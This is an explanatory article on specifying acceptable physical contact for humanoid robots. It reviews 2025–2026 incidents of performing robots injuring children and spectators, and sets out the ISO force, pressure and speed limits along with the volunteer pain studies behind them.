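# Specifying acceptable physical contact for general-purpose humanoid robots

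## Robots that touch people: the basic concepts

A humanoid is a robot with arms and a roughly human body plan. Most current models walk on two legs and must balance actively to stay upright. Makers describe them as general-purpose, meaning that one machine should do many jobs in many places. Some of those places are full of people who have nothing to do with the robot. Such a robot will eventually touch someone, by accident or because the job requires it. A contact rule specifies what contact a robot may make with a person, and under what conditions. Factories have used contact rules for years, mostly limits on force, pressure and speed, but there is much less guidance for robots elsewhere.

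### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot performing a martial-arts routine at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, Xinjiang, hit a young boy in the abdomen during a spinning kick. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) describes footage of the boy doubling over in pain. 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly) reported in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) that no hard barrier separated the robot from the audience and that many children were watching from close by.

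The boy seems to have escaped serious injury. The organisers said he did not need hospital treatment (Kowal, 2026, *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*). His mother complained that staff were slow to respond (The Online Citizen). The parents went to the police, and *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (TVB News, 2026) mentions criticism of the park for not apologising. The parents also claimed that staff were steering the robot and gave no help afterwards, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from the Russian state outlet RT en Español.

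Much about the event remains unclear. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, does not establish why the robot kicked the boy and identifies the robot only as a likely G1, a model from the Chinese company Unitree. Kowal assumes that the robot was running a programmed sequence and that the boy was in the wrong place. This is compatible with the parents' claim, since an operator can start a stored routine by remote control. In a subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) writes that engineers call the robot's behaviour intended, but quotes no engineer.

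The force of the robot's kick is also unknown. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, puts the kicking force of a G1 at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object, but gives no source. Prada instead repeats figures for the robot's weight, about 70 pounds (32 kilograms), and its joint torque, or twisting force, which can exceed 100 newton metres. A torque of 100 newton metres produces a steady push of about 170 newtons at the end of a 0.6-metre leg, but a swinging leg also has momentum, so the peak force depends on its speed, the mass behind it and how far the body gives way.

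Even a good measurement would leave other questions open, such as where on the body the foot landed. In November 2025, a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four milk teeth and still has a scar on her upper lip, according to the Chinese news service 紫牛新闻 in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). Nobody measured that kick either, so the two cases can't be compared cleanly, but it would be odd to apply the same limit to a stomach and a mouth.

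Both victims were small children, whose heads are within reach of a robot's foot and who cannot judge what a robot is about to do. They were also bystanders, meaning people near a robot who have not bought it, trained on it or agreed to its use. Probably neither had agreed to the risk. The boy in Urumqi was watching a show, and the girl in Xiangyang was visiting a museum with her kindergarten. The museum said that the robot was still in rehearsal and that its operator misjudged the safe distance. The girl's mother says that there was no barrier and that nobody has produced the training records or operating logs she asked for. The parties settled in August 2026, and the museum's robot shows continue, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026).

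A robot can also harm people without touching them, and limits on force cannot prevent this kind of harm. TVB News reports that some members of Hong Kong's Legislative Council raised safety concerns during a discussion of robot technology after a robot in Macao startled an elderly woman, who then went to hospital.

### Where humanoids meet the public in late 2026

Most of the known injuries happened at public shows, and the business is growing quickly. *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (胡, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a consultancy's estimate that robot rental in China was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026. A former rental operator told the outlet that a quick learner can work a common model after an hour or two, and that the job requires no licence. Prices have also fallen. According to 中国新闻周刊, one leading maker was selling a humanoid for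 99,000 yuan in 2025, and some newer products cost less than 10,000. Science museums, shopping centres and amusement parks now run regular shows, and at least one wedding company has rented a small robot to act as a flower child.

Humanoids also work in roles that involve little or no touching. Xinhua's *General-purpose pop-up robot store opens in New York, featuring Chinese makers* covers a shop where visitors could interact with humanoids in June 2026. It also quotes a co-founder of IntBot, a Silicon Valley start-up, who said the company's robots operate in hotels and airports and that about 500 travellers a day use the one at a South Korean terminal. Those robots give directions and information.

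Humanoids for homes and unfenced workplaces have so far been ordered more than used. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reported in October that 1X, which makes a household humanoid, and the industrial suppliers Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics had large pre-orders for robots that will work alongside people. He expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months and considers the safety standards nowhere near ready.

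In the meantime, venues write their own rules. A manager at one Chinese amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that his staff forbid large, fast movements while a robot interacts with children, and that they clear the crowd before any big move. These contact rules are sensible, but they contain no force limit and depend entirely on the staff. The manager said that without a common standard, operators do not know what counts as compliance. 胡 reports that Beijing's economic development zone has begun a trial that goes a little further, with official approval for commercial robot shows, a safety officer on site and an electronic fence around the performing area.

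### Collaborative applications and their four modes

Industry faced this problem earlier, when companies began removing the fences around robot arms. A collaborative robot application is an industrial robot installation designed so that people can share its working space. The word "application" matters because the same arm can be fairly harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a blade. Engineers therefore assess the arm, tool, workpiece and task together.

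The main reference is ISO 10218, an international standard in two parts. A technical standard sets out requirements that a committee of experts has agreed for a product or process, and it usually becomes binding only when a law or contract refers to it. At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a text moves from working draft to committee draft, draft international standard and final draft, with national bodies commenting and voting. Little can change after the final draft, but a requirement in an early draft may not appear in the published standard.

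The current edition of ISO 10218 dates from February 2025. It absorbed an older specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, which distinguished four modes:

- Hand guiding: a person leads the robot with a control device, and the robot moves only as that person directs.
- Safety-related stop: the robot halts when a person enters the shared space and stays still until the person has left.
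- Speed and separation monitoring: sensors track the distance to people, and the robot slows or stops before it can reach anyone.
- Power and force limiting: the robot may touch a person, but its force and pressure must stay below set limits.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an explainer by a member of the responsible standards committees, lists only three types of collaboration in the 2025 edition and leaves out the stop. The four-way division is still useful because it shows how differently the modes treat contact. The stop and distance monitoring are meant to prevent contact. Hand guiding allows contact that the person has chosen. Only power and force limiting allows unplanned contact, and it limits how hard that contact may be.

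Robot shows often have none of these protections. An engineer on a government expert panel told 胡 that crowds easily block a robot's sensors, that robots do not reliably avoid moving people, and that many shows run robots at full torque and range of movement for spectacle. In March 2026, at a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province, a performing humanoid's leg struck a boy who had crossed the cordon. The rental company said the robot cannot break off a movement promptly once it has received the command. That would be a plain defect in an industrial robot, because the list that IBF Solutions reproduces requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop. But ISO 10218 covers industrial workplaces and excludes the general public, so it did not apply in Linyi.

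### Force, pressure and room to recoil

Power and force limiting uses two quantities that everyday speech tends to mix up. Force is the total push, in newtons. Pressure is that push divided by the area that receives it:

pressure = force ÷ area

A drawing pin shows the difference between force and pressure. The thumb pushes on the head, and the point passes the same force on to the wall. If the head is 10 millimetres across and the point 0.2 millimetres, the head has 2,500 times the area, so the pressure at the point is 2,500 times as high. This is why the pin can pierce the wall without hurting the thumb.

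A robot needs limits on both pressure and force. IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged contact, such as with the corner of a tool or workpiece, and force limits for broad contact with an arm or a padded surface. A humanoid can make both kinds of contact, because its forearm may be broad and smooth while its fingertips and the edges of its feet are narrow. A force reading alone would not distinguish between them.

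The other distinction is whether the body part can move away once contact has begun. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps or presses a body part that cannot recoil, such as a hand between a gripper and a table. In transient contact, the robot gives a brief knock and the body part moves away, as when an arm bumps someone's shoulder in passing. The severity of a knock depends mainly on the robot's speed and the mass in motion. A clamp lasts for as long as the motors keep pushing or the weight stays in place, so even a slow robot can cause injury.

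The Urumqi kick looks like transient contact, because the boy was standing free and could bend away from the foot. If he had been standing against a wall, the same kick could have trapped him. The kind of contact therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the robot's program, which would have been identical in both cases. Engineers know where the walls and tables are in a factory cell, but a robot that walks through a crowd keeps encountering new ones.

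### Programmed paths and learned controllers

The usual way to check a collaborative application depends on the robot repeating the same path. An engineer programs the path, runs it, and looks for points where the robot could hit or trap someone. At those points, the engineer lets the robot strike a measuring device and reduces its speed until force and pressure fall below the limits. The result stays valid until someone changes the path or the tool, which requires new measurements.

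A learned controller is a neural network that determines the robot's movements. In many recent humanoids it is a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. It takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to clear the table, and outputs the next short stretch of movement. It repeats this with new images, often several times a second. The training and the camera images determine the path, which no programmer writes, so a moved chair or a child in the doorway can produce a movement that the robot has never made before.

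This rules out the first step of the factory check, because there is no finite list of paths to run. Developers can test a learned controller in many situations and count the failures, but the result is a statistical estimate that is only as good as the choice of situations. Koetsier reports a related warning from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit that a polished demonstration shows what a robot does under ideal conditions, not in the rare and ambiguous moments that decide whether it is safe. The point holds even though iMerit has a commercial interest in selling robot makers more data.

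The two approaches can be combined. A performing humanoid often follows a fixed choreography while a trained network adjusts its joints to keep it upright. From what is known, the Urumqi robot worked roughly this way. The kick was part of the act, and nothing suggests that a network generated it. An engineer could therefore have calculated the kick's reach beforehand, and a barrier at that distance would have protected the boy. A robot that roams freely under a learned controller has no fixed point from which to measure such a distance.

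### Four kinds of contact

Most of the injuries so far come from accidental collisions, meaning contact that is not part of the robot's task and that the person did not want. The Urumqi and Xiangyang cases are examples. 中国新闻周刊 describes another in Chengdu in February 2026, in which a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned route, walked towards the audience and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising.

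Functional touch is contact that a task needs, such as steadying someone who is standing up from a chair. A rule for functional touch cannot simply minimize force, because a robot that lets go too early may cause the fall it was meant to prevent. Social touch is contact meant to communicate, such as a tap on the shoulder or a hug. The forces are usually small, and whether the touch is acceptable depends much more on who touches whom, where, and whether the person wanted it than on force.

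A fall onto a person needs separate treatment because the robot is no longer carrying out a planned movement. Earlier in 2026, a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, fell and thrashed its limbs, one of which gave a man a bloody nose, according to The Online Citizen. Newer, more athletic models also fall. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's H2-X, a machine for security and rescue work, failed a side flip at an event in Hangzhou in October and lost part of a leg. A falling robot can hit a person and then clamp them against the ground under its weight.

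Contact can change from one kind to another during a single event. A robot helping someone out of a chair may stumble and land on them. The person may also start the contact, as in Linyi, where children climbed over the cordon because they wanted to touch the robots. The force and pressure limits in ISO 10218 deal with a much narrower case, in which a worker unintentionally reaches into the robot's area and the robot's arm hits or traps part of the worker's body.

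## Force and pressure limits for each region of the body

ISO published limits for this narrower case in 2016, in ISO/TS 15066. The second part of ISO 10218, which deals with complete robot installations, now carries them unchanged in Annex M of its 2025 edition. Both documents cost money, but DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a free information sheet from the German statutory accident insurers, contains the full list. It covers 29 points on the body, from the middle of the forehead to the calf muscle, in 12 regions. Each point has its own pressure limit, while all the points in a region share one force limit. These are the limits for quasi-static contact, or clamping:

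| Body region | Peak pressure (N/cm²) | Force (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 |
| Face | 110 | 65 |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 |
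| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 |

A force of 65 newtons is roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, and 220 newtons is roughly the weight of a 22-kilogram one. For transient contact (a brief knock), both limits double everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face, which have no transient limit.

A contact has to stay below the force limit and the pressure limit at once. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, write the combined rule as a function of the contact area:

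largest permitted force = pressure limit × area, if the area is smaller than force limit ÷ pressure limit

largest permitted force = force limit, if the area is larger

For the face, the force limit is 65 newtons and the pressure limit is 110 newtons per square centimetre, so the pressure limit is stricter when the contact area is below about 0.6 square centimetres (65 ÷ 110). A knob that touches 0.3 square centimetres of cheek may press with up to 33 newtons, while a broad pad may press with up to 65. These figures assume even pressure, but in practice pressure peaks at edges and corners, and the limit applies to the highest peak.

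### The pressure limits and the onset of pain

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University Medical Center in Mainz. Muttray, Melia and colleagues tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry (*Kollaborierende Roboter*, 2014). A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against each of the 29 points with steadily increasing force. *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), a summary from IFA, the insurers' research institute that developed the machine, says the subjects pressed a button at their pain threshold, the point where pressure starts to become pain. The team measured every point three times.

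DGUV states that each pressure limit is the third quartile of these thresholds, which means that about 75 of the 100 subjects already felt pain at the limit. The Mainz report confirms that the limits were set this way: its third quartiles, rounded to the nearest ten, match all 29 pressure limits.

Many subjects felt pain well below the limit. The face limit of 110 N/cm² comes from the jaw muscle, where half the subjects felt pain at or below 66 N/cm² and the most sensitive tenth at or below 34. At the thigh muscle, the limit of 250 N/cm² is twice the median threshold. Women had lower thresholds than men at most points. At the breastbone, where the limit is 120 N/cm², the average threshold was 68 for women and 106 for men, so probably more than three in four women would feel pain at that limit.

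Pain at this level does not imply injury. Muttray and colleagues counted 16 small bruises, on 10 people, in 12,047 measurements, and none after the first round of pressing. They conclude that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warn against simply applying it to people who are ill. However, this conclusion applies to each person's own threshold. The machine stopped when the subject signalled pain, so most subjects never experienced the pressure that later became the limit.

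The pressure values are also partly estimated. At the jaw muscle, the median subject felt pain at 15 N. Spread evenly over the plunger's area of about 2 cm², that force would produce roughly 8 N/cm², but the median peak pressure was 66 N/cm². The pressure-sensitive film used to find the peak did not reach the plunger's corners, so the team estimated the values there. They also corrected for sideways forces on the rounded edges and scaled the result to match the measured force.

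In *Pressure pain thresholds*, the journal article on the experiment, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues conclude only that peak pressure could be relevant to the onset of pain. They advise caution with the values for the forehead, breastbone, abdomen and bony points of the spine, because peak pressures there varied more between measurements of the same person.

### The force limits and slight injury

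According to DGUV, IFA derived the force limits from about 180 publications rather than measuring them in this way. The limits mark the threshold of injuries below grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Muttray and colleagues quote the working definition in the insurers' earlier recommendations. It rules out deep, bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton, but allows bruises.

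The pressure limits in the table therefore concern the onset of pain, and the force limits concern the onset of injury. DGUV points out that even a soft push can overload deeper tissue or knock a person over, so soft pushes need a force limit too.

In 2017 DGUV considered the force limits sufficiently conservative and announced further research. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, noted that the existing limits were based on a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments with people. This criticism is fair for the force limits, but the pressure limits came from the Mainz experiment.

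### Brief knocks and the head

People tolerate a higher peak force or pressure if it lasts only a fraction of a second. The studies that DGUV cites support a factor of at least two for such transient contact, and usually more, so the committee's choice of two looked cautious. A robot may therefore clamp a person's chest with up to 140 newtons and knock against it with up to 280.

DGUV does not explain why the head has no such factor, but the reason may be that its design rules require the workplace layout to exclude any contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse. A doubled limit would define an acceptable blow to a part of the body that the robot is not supposed to hit at all. If designers cannot exclude head contact, they must minimize it and measure what remains. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

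This works in a factory, where the designer can keep the robot's arm below shoulder height or put up a transparent screen. It helps little in cases like the kick to the girl's face in Xiangyang. DGUV limits its guidance to industrial systems and explicitly excludes household and service robots.

### How engineers measure a contact

In the usual factory check, the robot strikes a measuring device that imitates the human body. The device consists of a force sensor, a spring, a layer of padding and a pressure film. The spring and padding depend on the body region. DGUV specifies a spring stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre under 21 millimetres of very soft padding for the abdomen, and a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre for the forehead. At the force limits, the abdomen spring compresses by 11 millimetres and the forehead spring by less than 1 millimetre.

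The engineer fixes the measuring device in place, even when measuring a free knock, to make the results repeatable. The sensor takes at least 1,000 readings a second, and a filter removes frequencies above 100 hertz. In a clamp, the lasting force and pressure must stay below the quasi-static limits, and any initial peak must stay below the transient limits. In a free knock, only the peak must be checked, against the transient limits.

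If the pressure is still too high after the engineer lowers the robot's force and speed, the design has to change, for example with padding or larger contact surfaces. Only safety-rated functions count in the test. These are protective control functions built and tested to a stated reliability. If ordinary software also slows the robot, the engineer has to switch it off for the test or assume the worst case.

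Behrens and Zimmermann calculated the stiffness of the body from volunteers' responses to impacts and found large differences from the values specified for the test device's springs. The pelvic bone had a stiffness of 78 newtons per millimetre and the shin 144, while the standard springs for those regions have 25 and 60. A device that is softer than the body gives way further and records a lower peak force, so a robot could pass the test and still hit a person harder than the limit allows. For the abdomen, the spring is too stiff, at 10 against a measured 1.7, so the device would record too high a peak.

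Pressure film wrinkles on a very soft surface and then records false peaks, so more lifelike padding would not solve the problem. Behrens and Zimmermann therefore propose one fairly hard layer, 7 millimetres thick, with a choice of five springs. But even the stiffest combination reached only 74 newtons per millimetre. They calculated 233 for the forehead, where a hard blow is most dangerous, so the device would still be much too soft there.

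### The Fraunhofer volunteer studies

The same insurers paid for a more complete set of experiments at Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg. Between 2015 and 2019, its researchers and doctors from the local university tested more than 100 healthy people of working age and collected about 29,000 results. Behrens and Pliske used two contact bodies: a 14-millimetre aluminium square with rounded edges to represent a fairly sharp robot part, and a 30-millimetre foam disc to represent a blunt one.

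To test clamping, the team used the same type of machine as in Mainz. The volunteer used a hand-held switch to make the rod recoil as soon as the pressure became slightly painful. To test knocks, the researchers released a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kilograms from increasing heights until the volunteer said "stop". Its top speed was 1.25 metres per second. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the impact. The threshold lay somewhere between the last painless impact and the first painful one, so the researchers estimated it as the midpoint.

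The proposed values for the neck muscle are estimates based on the jaw muscle. The neck muscle was not tested because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a volunteer might have lost consciousness and fallen.

The experiments confirmed that people tolerate more force in a knock than in a clamp, and more from a broad object than from a small one. Behrens and Pliske again took the third quartile as the limit, so the new values carry the same meaning for the person touched: about three in four measured thresholds lie at or below them. Their force limits differ considerably from those in ISO/TS 15066:

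| Body region | Clamping, ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Clamping, Behrens and Pliske (N) | Knock, ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Knock, Behrens and Pliske (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 50 | none | 70 |
| Chest | 140 | 60–90 | 280 | 110–120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 100 | 360 | 150 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 130–190 | 280 | 250–480 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 160–170 | 440 | 220–310 |
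| Lower legs | 130 | 150 | 260 | 270–280 |

The old limits are about right for hands and lower legs, but on the trunk they allow forces that hurt almost everyone. In 134 clamping tests on the chest muscle with the foam disc, the highest pain threshold was 110 newtons, below the limit of 140. The old force limits were meant to prevent injury, so this result does not refute them, but they should not be described as pain limits. The new values also cover knocks to the head, which the old limits did not, with 130 newtons for the forehead, 80 for the temple and 70 for the jaw. These too are only pain thresholds, and they do not make it acceptable for a robot to hit people on the head.

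Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz clamping test on a control group of 11 people in Magdeburg and found similar forces but different pressures. At the jaw muscle, the third quartile for force was 21 newtons in Mainz and 28 in Magdeburg, while the corresponding pressures were 110 and 32 N/cm². The two teams most likely measured or calculated pressure differently, because the forces should have differed as well if the Magdeburg volunteers had simply been more sensitive.

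Another reason to doubt the Mainz values is that, combined with the Fraunhofer results for knocks, they would imply that a brief knock to the abdomen hurts at less than half the pressure of a slow squeeze, which contradicts the rest of the data. Behrens and Pliske also mention a South Korean study from 2019 with results close to theirs. They do not believe that the Mainz pressures are people's real pain thresholds, and they recommend much lower limits for most points, such as 30 N/cm² instead of 110 for the jaw muscle and 80 instead of 250 for the thigh muscle. Their case is persuasive, but a study of 11 people is weak grounds for replacing the results of a study of 100.

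Force and pressure may also not be quite the right quantities to limit. Behrens and Zimmermann describe another Fraunhofer experiment, commissioned by Panasonic, with square contact bodies of three sizes. Pain began at similar depths of indentation but at markedly different forces. They infer that pain depends on how far the tissue deforms. If so, a force limit is valid only for contact surfaces similar to the one used to derive it, and limits from a 30-millimetre disc may be stricter than necessary for a robot's broad forearm.

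*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later article on the method by Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, still describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept them.

### A stricter draft for machinery in general

Much lower limits appear in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report with the number ISO/DTR 21260. A technical report offers information and guidance, not requirements. This one comes from the committee for machinery safety and covers moving machine parts of all kinds, including contact that is intentional. It sorts contacts by type and frequency, and ignores differences between body regions:

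| Group | Type of contact | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Brief, below the pain limit | 44 | 56 | Any |
| G2 | Brief, above the pain limit | 120 | 150 | At most once a day per person |
| G3 | Sustained, below the pain limit | 22 | 28 | Any |
| G4 | Sustained, stronger than G3 | 43 | 54 | At most once a day per person |

A fifth group covers sliding contact, such as a moving part brushing along the skin. The draft limits the sideways stress to 5 N/cm² for a single pass and 2.5 N/cm² for rubbing that lasts more than 30 minutes. For brief contact, it also limits the energy the machine delivers per square centimetre, which affects how fast the machine may move.

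All the force limits assume a contact area of at least 0.8 square centimetres, and they almost exactly equal the pressure limits multiplied by that area. Over any larger area, contact reaches the force limit before the pressure limit. A force of 60 newtons spread over a wide pad therefore still exceeds the 44-newton limit for frequent brief contact, even if it feels gentle.

This draft's limits are much lower than those in ISO/TS 15066. Below the neck, the older limits for clamping run from 110 to 220 newtons, which is 5 to 10 times the draft's limit for frequent sustained contact and about 2.5 to 5 times its once-a-day limit. This is partly because the draft's limits are meant to keep repeated contact painless, whereas the older force limits are meant only to prevent injury. The draft also applies each limit to the whole body, so each has to be low enough for the more sensitive parts.

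The Mainz data allow a rough test of whether the G3 limits are painless. If the pressure limit of 28 N/cm² refers to peak pressure, fewer than a tenth of the subjects felt pain at that limit at each of the 29 points. The force limit is less reassuring, because more than a quarter of the subjects felt pain at the abdomen below 22 newtons. The comparison is a little unfair, because the draft does not allow corners as tight as the plunger's.

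The once-a-day condition allows contacts that hurt and may leave a minor bruise, but limits how often they can happen to the same person. ISO/TS 15066 has no comparable limit on frequency. In a factory, an engineer can estimate how often a worker and a machine will collide. To stay within this limit, a humanoid in a shopping centre would have to recognise each person and record whom it had already bumped into, and several robots in the same building would have to share that record. The practical alternative is to apply the limits for painless contact to everyone.

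Other parts of the draft fit humanoids better. It treats lifting or moving a person separately and allows whatever force the task needs, provided the machine applies it gradually. The older table was designed for accidents and has no equivalent. But the draft focuses on adults and excludes contact above the shoulders, which designers must prevent. It also leaves out what happens after the first contact, such as a fall.

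The draft has no official standing yet. National standards bodies voted on it between July and September 2025, and ISO then referred it back to the committee. In May 2026 ISO still listed it as unpublished, so its numbers may change.

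## From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer cannot apply a force limit directly to an arm that is moving freely, because there is no force until the arm touches someone. In a brief knock, the force peaks within about a hundredth of a second, which leaves the robot almost no time to react, so it must already be moving slowly enough before contact. ISO/TS 15066 contains a formula that converts the force limit for a body region into the highest speed at which a robot may hit that region.

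### Two masses and a spring

The formula models a collision as a mass m_R (the robot) hitting a mass m_H (the body part) along a straight line, with the soft tissue between them acting as a spring of stiffness k. Both masses are effective masses, meaning the share of the robot's or the body's mass that takes part in the impact at that point and in that direction. The speed v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, which is the robot's own speed if the body part is at rest.

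On contact the spring shortens, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, v*, because the spring is then at its shortest. Momentum does not change, so:

m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × v*

The kinetic energy is ½ m_R v² before contact and ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² at the peak. The spring has absorbed the difference. Replacing v* with m_R v ÷ (m_R + m_H) gives:

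energy in the spring = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, but never less than half of it. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F² ÷ 2k. If F is the force limit, the highest permitted speed follows:

½ μ v² = F² ÷ 2k

v = F ÷ √(kμ)

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reach the same result in a critical review of the standard. They point out that ISO/TS 15066 assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not spring apart. The assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any rebound begins. The paper's formula for the speed in terms of the stored energy U contains an error and should read v = √(2U ÷ μ).

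### A forearm and a thigh

The standard supplies a stiffness and an effective mass for each body region, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) reproduce in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms knocks against a forearm that is free to recoil. The force limit is 320 newtons, the stiffness is 40 newtons per millimetre (40,000 newtons per metre) and the forearm's effective mass is 2 kilograms:

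μ = (4 × 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 1.33 kg

v = 320 ÷ √(40,000 × 1.33) = 1.39 m/s

For the thigh, the limit is 440 newtons, the stiffness is 50 newtons per millimetre and the effective mass is 75 kilograms:

μ = (4 × 75) ÷ (4 + 75) = 3.80 kg

v = 440 ÷ √(50,000 × 3.80) = 1.01 m/s

The force limit is higher for the thigh than for the forearm, but the robot has to approach the thigh more slowly. A standing person's leg cannot swing out of the way, so the standard counts the whole body weight, though Zanella and colleagues put the mass of the thigh alone at about 9.8 kilograms. A forearm moves off with the robot, so only a third of the robot's kinetic energy goes into compressing the tissue, compared with about 95 per cent for the thigh.

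Contact at these speeds can hurt, because the force limits come from injury data, although Zanella and colleagues describe them as pain thresholds. For a knock to the chest, the 280-newton limit allows the same 4-kilogram robot to move at 0.93 m/s. The pain-based limits of 110 to 120 newtons from the Fraunhofer volunteer studies would allow about 0.4 m/s.

Errors in stiffness affect the permitted speed less than errors in force do, because the speed depends on the square root of the stiffness k, but the effect can still be large. Using the shin stiffness that Behrens and Zimmermann calculated, 144 newtons per millimetre instead of 60, would lower the permitted speed by about a third.

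### Contact area

The examples so far assume a contact broad enough for the force limit to apply. On a smaller contact, the pressure limit allows less force than the force limit does. The pressure limit for a knock to the forearm muscle is 360 N/cm², so a corner that touches 0.3 cm² may press with at most 108 N, and the permitted speed falls from 1.39 to 0.47 m/s. Doubling the area to 0.6 cm² doubles the permitted speed to 0.94 m/s. Above about 0.9 cm², the force limit is the stricter of the two, and a larger area no longer raises the permitted speed.

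Zanella and colleagues leave out this ceiling. They write that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles the allowable speed, because the standard's force limits are based on an area of no more than 1 square centimetre. But DGUV took the force limits from injury studies and requires a contact to meet both limits. Following the paper's advice for the forearm would produce twice the permitted force.

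### A clamped body part

If a wall or table stops the body part from moving, the robot in effect hits something of infinite mass. The reduced mass then equals the robot's own effective mass, and the formula becomes v = F ÷ √(k × m_R). Zanella and colleagues criticise the standard for not making this change. The standard lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the same masses.

The table shows the results for a robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, with the lower force limits for clamping in the last column:

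| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Free to recoil (m/s) | Clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 75 | 4.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 40 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| Hands and fingers | 75 | 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.26 |
| Thighs and knees | 50 | 75 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Lower legs | 60 | 75 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

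Clamping makes the most difference for hands and arms, which are light and normally reduce the force of an impact by moving. The face has the lowest limit in both columns because it is stiff and its force limit is only 65 newtons.

It is unclear whether the lower force limit should apply to every clamped impact. Many collaborative robots detect a collision and spring back, so they may hit a hand on a table without holding it there. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, show that the specification contradicts itself on this case. One passage defines quasi-static contact as contact in which the body part cannot recoil, while another also requires the force to last. A brief blow to a trapped hand meets only the first condition.

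The choice greatly affects the permitted speed. If an engineer treats the blow as an ordinary transient contact and enters the hand's usual mass of 0.6 kilograms, the permitted speeds for the four robots that Kirschner and colleagues examined are about 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. With an infinite mass, they are 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. The team did not test the higher speeds, because it expected forces above the 500 newtons that its measuring device could take.

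DGUV's measuring rules suggest a compromise, since they apply the lower limit to the lasting force but not to the first peak. For the clamped forearm, this would allow 0.80 m/s instead of 0.40 m/s. That is reasonable only if the robot reliably lets go, so the release has to be a safety-rated function.

### The robot's effective mass

The remaining input is the robot's effective mass. ISO/TS 15066 offers a simple rule:

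m_R = half the mass of all moving parts + payload

The payload includes the tool and whatever the robot is carrying. The rule ignores the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, although both matter. For example, a sideways blow to the tip of a uniform rod hinged at the other end makes the rod swing, and the tip responds like a mass one third as heavy as the rod. A blow along the rod's length cannot make it swing, so the effective mass also includes whatever the hinge is attached to. The rule would use half the rod's mass, which is too high for the sideways blow and far too low for the lengthwise one.

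The more exact formula takes account of posture and direction:

1 ÷ m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of the impact. The Jacobian matrix J converts the speeds of the joints into the speed of the contact point, and the matrix M describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration. Both matrices change as the arm moves, so the controller has to recalculate the mass continually, which requires an accurate model of the robot and its load.

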